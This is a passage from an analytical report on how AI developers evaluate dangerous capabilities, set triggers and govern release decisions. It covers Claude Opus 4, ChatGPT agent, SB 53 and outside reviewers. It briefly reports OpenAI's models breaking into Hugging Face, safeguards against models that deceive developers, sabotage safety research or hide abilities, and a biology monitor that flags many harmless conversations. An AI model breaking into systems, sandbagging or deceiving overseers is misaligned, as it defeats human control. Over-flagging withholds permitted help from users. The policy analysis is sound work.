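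Other overlaps between domains are less safe to rely on. OpenAI also uses its biological evaluations as indicators of chemical weapons risk. But Anthropic's red-teamers generally rated Mythos 5's help more highly in chemistry than in biology, so a developer that tested only biology might have underestimated the chemical risk.

Adaptive testing reduces the number of questions needed. Evaluators estimate each question's difficulty from earlier models' results, then give the new model only the most informative questions. In the simplest statistical model of test scores, a question provides p × (1 − p) units of information, where p is the chance of a correct answer. This is highest, at 0.25, when p is 50%, and falls to 0.09 when p is 90%. So 100 questions that the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly provide as much information as about 278 questions that it has a 90% chance of answering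 correctly.

When deciding whether to escalate, evaluators should use questions that a model at the alert threshold would get right half the time. The decision depends on which side of the threshold the model is on, so measuring its score precisely adds little when the model is far from the threshold.

Adaptive testing assumes that questions that were hard for older models are hard for new ones. This is only roughly true, since AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on 10–30% of tasks, so evaluators should add some questions at random. Adaptive testing also saves more computing time than expert time. It is most useful for long agent tasks, where each run is expensive and staff have to check suspicious results by hand.

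Sharing one large study among several models could save the most effort, as the Frontier Model Forum suggests for threat simulations. If the 20-week biology evaluation in the illustration served four models, it would take five weeks of effort per model. Biology, autonomy and manipulation would then fit into 25 weeks with a value of 21, compared with 19 for cyber and autonomy.

That comparison assumes that the shared study is as informative about each model as a separate study would be. The new plan is better only if the shared biology study keeps more than 80% of its value. It might for a series of small updates to the same model. After a large jump in ability, the old study describes a weaker model, and the developer would need to run a new one.

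## Unclear results and who decides

Deep evaluations often end without a clear answer. A trial may be too small to show a difference, or a model may pass every quick test while nobody knows how much it would help a real attacker. The developer still has to decide what to do, usually with a launch date approaching.

### Three ways to respond

The developer can test further, add safeguards as if the model had crossed the capability threshold, or proceed and monitor how people use the model. The best choice depends largely on how likely the model is to be dangerous and how often further testing would reveal the danger.

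In an earlier example, a deep evaluation cost $2 million, found 80% of dangers and could avoid a loss of $200 million. Suppose that safeguards would prevent the loss entirely and cost $5 million, including the cost of blocking some harmless requests. Let p be the chance that the model is dangerous. In millions of dollars, proceeding without testing or safeguards costs 200p on average, and adding safeguards without testing costs 5. If the developer tests first, it pays 2 for the evaluation, then pays 5 for safeguards if the evaluation finds a danger or loses 200 if it misses one. The average cost is 2 + p × (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 200), or 2 + 44p.

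| Chance that the model is dangerous | Proceed and monitor | Test first | Add safeguards at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.0 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| 4% | 8.0 | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| 20% | 40.0 | 10.8 | 5.0 |

Testing first has the lowest expected loss only when the chance that the model is dangerous is between about 1.3% and 6.8%. Above that range, the developer should add safeguards without waiting, because the evaluation would miss one dangerous model in five. The upper limit falls as the evaluation becomes less reliable, and would be 60% if the evaluation never missed a dangerous model.

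In the table, monitoring has no cost and no benefit, which underrates it. A developer can reasonably proceed at a higher level of risk if harm would build up slowly and the developer could notice it and withdraw the model. This does not apply to an engineered pandemic or to a model whose weights anyone can download.

A developer can also combine these responses, as OpenAI did when it tightened its controls on Astra and kept testing.

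### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

Anthropic and OpenAI made prominent precautionary decisions in 2025. Anthropic explained that, under its policy at the time, a model needed stronger protections if it had reached a capability threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below one.

In May 2025 Anthropic could not determine which side of the threshold Claude Opus 4 was on. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the model did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some tasks used as proxies for weapons work, and that some outside red-teamers found it different in kind from any model they had tested. Anthropic also observed that a model's status takes longer to determine as the model gets closer to the threshold.

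The company therefore released Opus 4 with filters to block help with biological weapons and more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model. It had planned to do this for its next most advanced model anyway, partly to get practice before the protections became necessary. It said it would continue testing and might remove the protections if it found that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

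Later testing did not settle the question. Nine months later, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic had by then supported the laboratory trial with 153 novices, but it called the results ambiguous and said that such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. By June 2026 the company presumed that its most capable model was above the threshold, so the status of Opus 4 no longer mattered much.

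OpenAI faced a similar decision in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web, run programs and carry out long tasks. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) rated it High for biological and chemical risk, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The test results were mixed, and the company said it did not have "definitive evidence" that the system could give such help.

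| Test | ChatGPT agent | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended version of ProtocolQA | Below 42% | Median expert, 42% |
| Hands-on knowledge and troubleshooting | Between 63% and 80% | PhD expert at the 80th percentile, 63%; experts' consensus answers, 80% |
| Virology troubleshooting | Above 40%, but no better than earlier models | Average human, 40% |
| Ten very hard biology questions | 4 correct | OpenAI's o3 model, 1.5 correct on average |

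The last of these results came from SecureBio, a biosecurity group that tested ChatGPT agent for OpenAI. If the agent had been no better than o3, with the same 15% chance of answering each question correctly, it would still have got at least four right about 5% of the time. On two of SecureBio's other question sets, the agent seemed to change during testing. It began to answer after a few seconds of reasoning instead of a long search, and it scored below o3.

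Seven experts also spent three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse requests. They thought it could greatly help people who already had laboratory experience, but they found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. Nobody had measured what novices could achieve in a laboratory with the system's help, which was the evidence the definition of High required.

OpenAI based its decision on accumulated progress. Its earlier models had been close to the High level, and it reasoned that several small improvements could together bring a model to that level. This approach accounts for gradual progress that could be missed by comparing each model only with the one before it. Fortune (2025) reported that a member of OpenAI's staff thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the system without comprehensive safeguards. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear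 Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on weapons of mass destruction, praised the rating as an example for other developers.

The precaution became routine. OpenAI gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same rating and again admitted that evidence was missing. By February 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* simply noted that the company was treating the model as High in biology "like other recent models".

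Precaution has drawbacks for users. One of ChatGPT agent's safeguards was a second AI model that checked biology conversations for dangerous content. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, it caught 84% of the dangerous ones, but about 35% of the conversations it flagged were harmless. Precaution also weakens the reason to finish testing, because a result can hardly change the decision once the safeguards are in place. Anthropic also acknowledged that a company unsure whether its own model is dangerous can't easily persuade governments or competitors to act.

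### Who applies a trigger

The testing team makes the first judgements, some of which look purely technical. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that o3 scored 43% on the open-ended version of ProtocolQA when it could browse the web, just above the median expert's 42%. The team later removed more cases in which the model might have found the answers online, and o3's score fell below the expert's. The change was probably right, since the test is meant to measure reasoning, but it also moved the model from above a natural alert threshold to below it.

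At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group then reviews the evidence. According to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the group determined that neither model had reached the High level in any domain. Three months later, it recommended the High rating for ChatGPT agent. It also found the agent's safeguards sufficient, based on an internal report that OpenAI has published only in summary. Under the 2025 framework, the company's leadership makes the final decision and a board committee oversees it.

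At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, and normally approves Risk Reports together with the chief executive. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, an AI policy research organization, describe the exceptions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors, must also approve the report if the decision to go ahead rests partly on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what other companies' models already pose. Staff can report suspected violations anonymously, and an outside party checks once a year whether the company has followed its main procedures.

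Outside experts mostly supply evidence and opinions. SecureBio tested ChatGPT agent but had no vote on its rating, and Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report only in narrow circumstances. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argued that any substantial increase in capability should require approval from the board and the trust, and that some technical staff should also have a veto.

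### Disputes over whether a rule applied

A trigger can apply only after someone decides that a release falls under it. OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. AllSides (2025), summarizing a TechCrunch report, noted that the new models beat some of OpenAI's existing ones on certain tests, particularly in programming. A company spokesperson replied that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model".

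When CyberScoop asked OpenAI about its policy, the company cited its framework, which applies to new or updated releases if the model could plausibly reach a capability threshold and no existing safeguards report covers the resulting risks. It also cited a 2023 blog post in which it promised to prioritize safety testing for models more powerful than the industry's current best.

These two rules can give different answers. Once the leading models have passed a capability threshold, a model that isn't the most powerful in the industry might pass it too. The framework's rule is better because it depends on how dangerous a model is instead of how it ranks. But to apply it, OpenAI has to judge whether a model has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, and a screening evaluation is the obvious way to find out. A company that makes this judgement without testing could exempt a model that a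 test would have flagged.

The missing system card left outsiders unable to check whether OpenAI had tested GPT-4.1, though it does not prove that OpenAI failed to test it. By contrast, OpenAI assessed ChatGPT agent in detail and raised its rating, even though the system belonged to the same family as o3 and much of what was new about it was its tools. Whether a release gets a new model name is a poor guide to how much testing it needs.

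The February 2026 dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI treated as High in cyber, was about the wording of a rule. At that level, OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards against a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. Fortune (2026) reported a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI appeared to have violated California's SB 53 by releasing the model without those safeguards.

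OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but agreed that the wording was "ambiguous". It said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report released with GPT-5.3-Codex, which explained that a High rating in cyber did not by itself require the extra safeguards. OpenAI's reading may be what the drafters intended, but outsiders learned of it from that report, too late to object before the disputed model's release.

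*ChatGPT Agent*, a July 2025 review of an earlier OpenAI release, had already complained that it was unclear which abilities would trigger the company's safeguards against misalignment. The most relevant ability seemed to be autonomy, which OpenAI did not appear to measure. The issue came up again in July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly put in place the safeguards its framework requires when staff use a powerful model on a large scale inside the company.

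### The cost of declaring a threshold crossed

When a trigger has serious consequences, the people who apply it have a reason to find that a model has not met it. Karnofsky described this problem from inside Anthropic. Under the old policy, the company would have had to pause or slow its work if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, for novel weapons or automated research. He expected this to damage Anthropic badly and bring little public benefit, since competitors would continue. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", although he did not think the company had made any unreasonable decisions.

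Karnofsky also believes Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to misuse for weapons without a strict policy, because the policy made that resistance a shared goal across many departments. He thinks a commitment helps when it is ambitious but achievable. Protecting a model against theft by a government was not achievable in the time available, so staff had little to gain from trying and a strong motive to argue that the requirement did not yet apply.

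In its own announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic put more weight on other reasons. It said that capability thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than expected, that governments had moved slowly, and that a single company might be unable to meet the highest requirements. Version 3.0 dropped the commitment to pause and introduced the Risk Reports, which are supposed to describe the level of risk, whatever it is. Karnofsky expects them to be more honest because an unwelcome conclusion carries no automatic penalty.

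Williams and Freund initially reacted negatively to the change but came to view it more favorably. They thought a company that could not put adequate safeguards in place had three choices. It could pause and fall behind, invoke an exception in its policy and continue, or drop the commitment and explain why. They preferred dropping the commitment, because a company relying on the exception would be tempted to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also worried that other companies would weaken their policies without publishing anything comparable to the Risk Reports.

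Mowshowitz was more critical. He wrote that nothing in the new policy stops a release, and that the requirement to make a strong argument for safety means little if Anthropic judges the strength of its own arguments. He also worried that a company with no commitment to pause would stop maintaining its practical ability to pause. He repeated another critic's point that if a company can't trust itself to measure a model's ability honestly when the result would hurt the company's interests, its attempt to govern itself has failed.

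Anthropic's declaration in November 2026 that it had met its automated research threshold is some evidence for Karnofsky's side, because the company might have been slower to declare this if doing so had required a pause. But the declaration mainly obliged Anthropic to pursue safety goals it had already set itself, so the critics can cite the same event as evidence that a trigger that is easy to admit may change very little, even if it is accurate.

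If people can't be trusted to make a finding that has bad consequences for them, someone else should make it. The incentive argument therefore supports reassigning the decision at least as well as it supports lighter consequences. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic help create outside review organizations by committing to work with them, since the company says few suitable ones exist.

### How the frameworks scored

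In December 2025, researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI graded the safety frameworks of 12 companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 scores, the researchers gave supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

Anthropic scored highest with 34% and the Canadian developer Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the group's best practice on every criterion.

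| Area | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Triggers belong mostly to the last area. The researchers looked for measurable indicators of risk, each paired with a measurable standard for safeguards. Under such a pair, a model whose test score reaches a stated level must have protections of a stated strength. The researchers also wanted companies to explain why each pair would keep the risk acceptable. Because the maximum was 39%, a company could not learn to do this well by copying its competitors. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without defining them.

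In governance, by contrast, companies could improve a great deal by copying each other. Only Anthropic described in any detail an executive in charge of risk, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Under many frameworks, a company "may consider" a serious step such as a pause, but it was unclear who would make the final decision. The researchers also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without explaining why.

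These grades measure what companies have written down, and a company could test carefully under a vague framework or ignore a precise one. The researchers acknowledge that their scoring was partly subjective and that it checked whether a commitment existed, not how good it was. Anthropic has also rewritten its policy since the grading, so its 34% is for the earlier version.

### Pressure from outside

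California's SB 53 lets the state enforce a company's own framework. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its framework, although the SaferAI researchers note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The duty to publish a framework starts at $500 million in annual revenue, and for a company with that revenue, the maximum fine for a single violation is 0.2% of revenue. The law also prohibits misleading statements about compliance, which may matter more to a company that depends on its reputation.

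A law that holds companies to their own safety promises can encourage vagueness, because a company that promises less is less likely to violate it. Mowshowitz wondered whether this was why Anthropic had described its new safety plans as goals instead of commitments. SB 53, as passed in 2025, also does not require developers to hire outside auditors, so regulators may depend on complaints like the Midas Project's to learn of violations.

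State attorneys general (2026) have also asked for internal records. In an August 2026 letter to OpenAI about the break-in at Hugging Face, they requested all materials on the company's policies for keeping evaluations safe, and on any concerns or complaints about the need for more safeguards during testing. The request does not establish wrongdoing, but such records could show whether staff had asked for deeper tests or closer monitoring and been overruled, which a system card would be unlikely to mention.

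In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and it can now evaluate a model itself. This could help most in a dispute like the one over GPT-4.1, because the Commission would not have to accept a company's view that a model needed no further testing. It would need its own experts and secure test environments to evaluate models well, especially in cyber.

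Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. The best-documented result so far is METR's investigation at Anthropic, although Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. OpenAI has begun to carry out its pledge by announcing its first embedded assessments in November 2026, but that announcement is much weaker evidence than a published review would be.

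These arrangements depend on the company's consent, and the company still decides what to do with the results. METR's review of Anthropic's August Risk Report came out after Anthropic had finished training two more models. Developers could make such reviews more useful by letting the outside group decide whether a model has reached an alert threshold, and by agreeing in advance to run the deep evaluation if it has. The group would need to see the screening results before launch, while there is still time to test further. The company would keep control of its release decisions.
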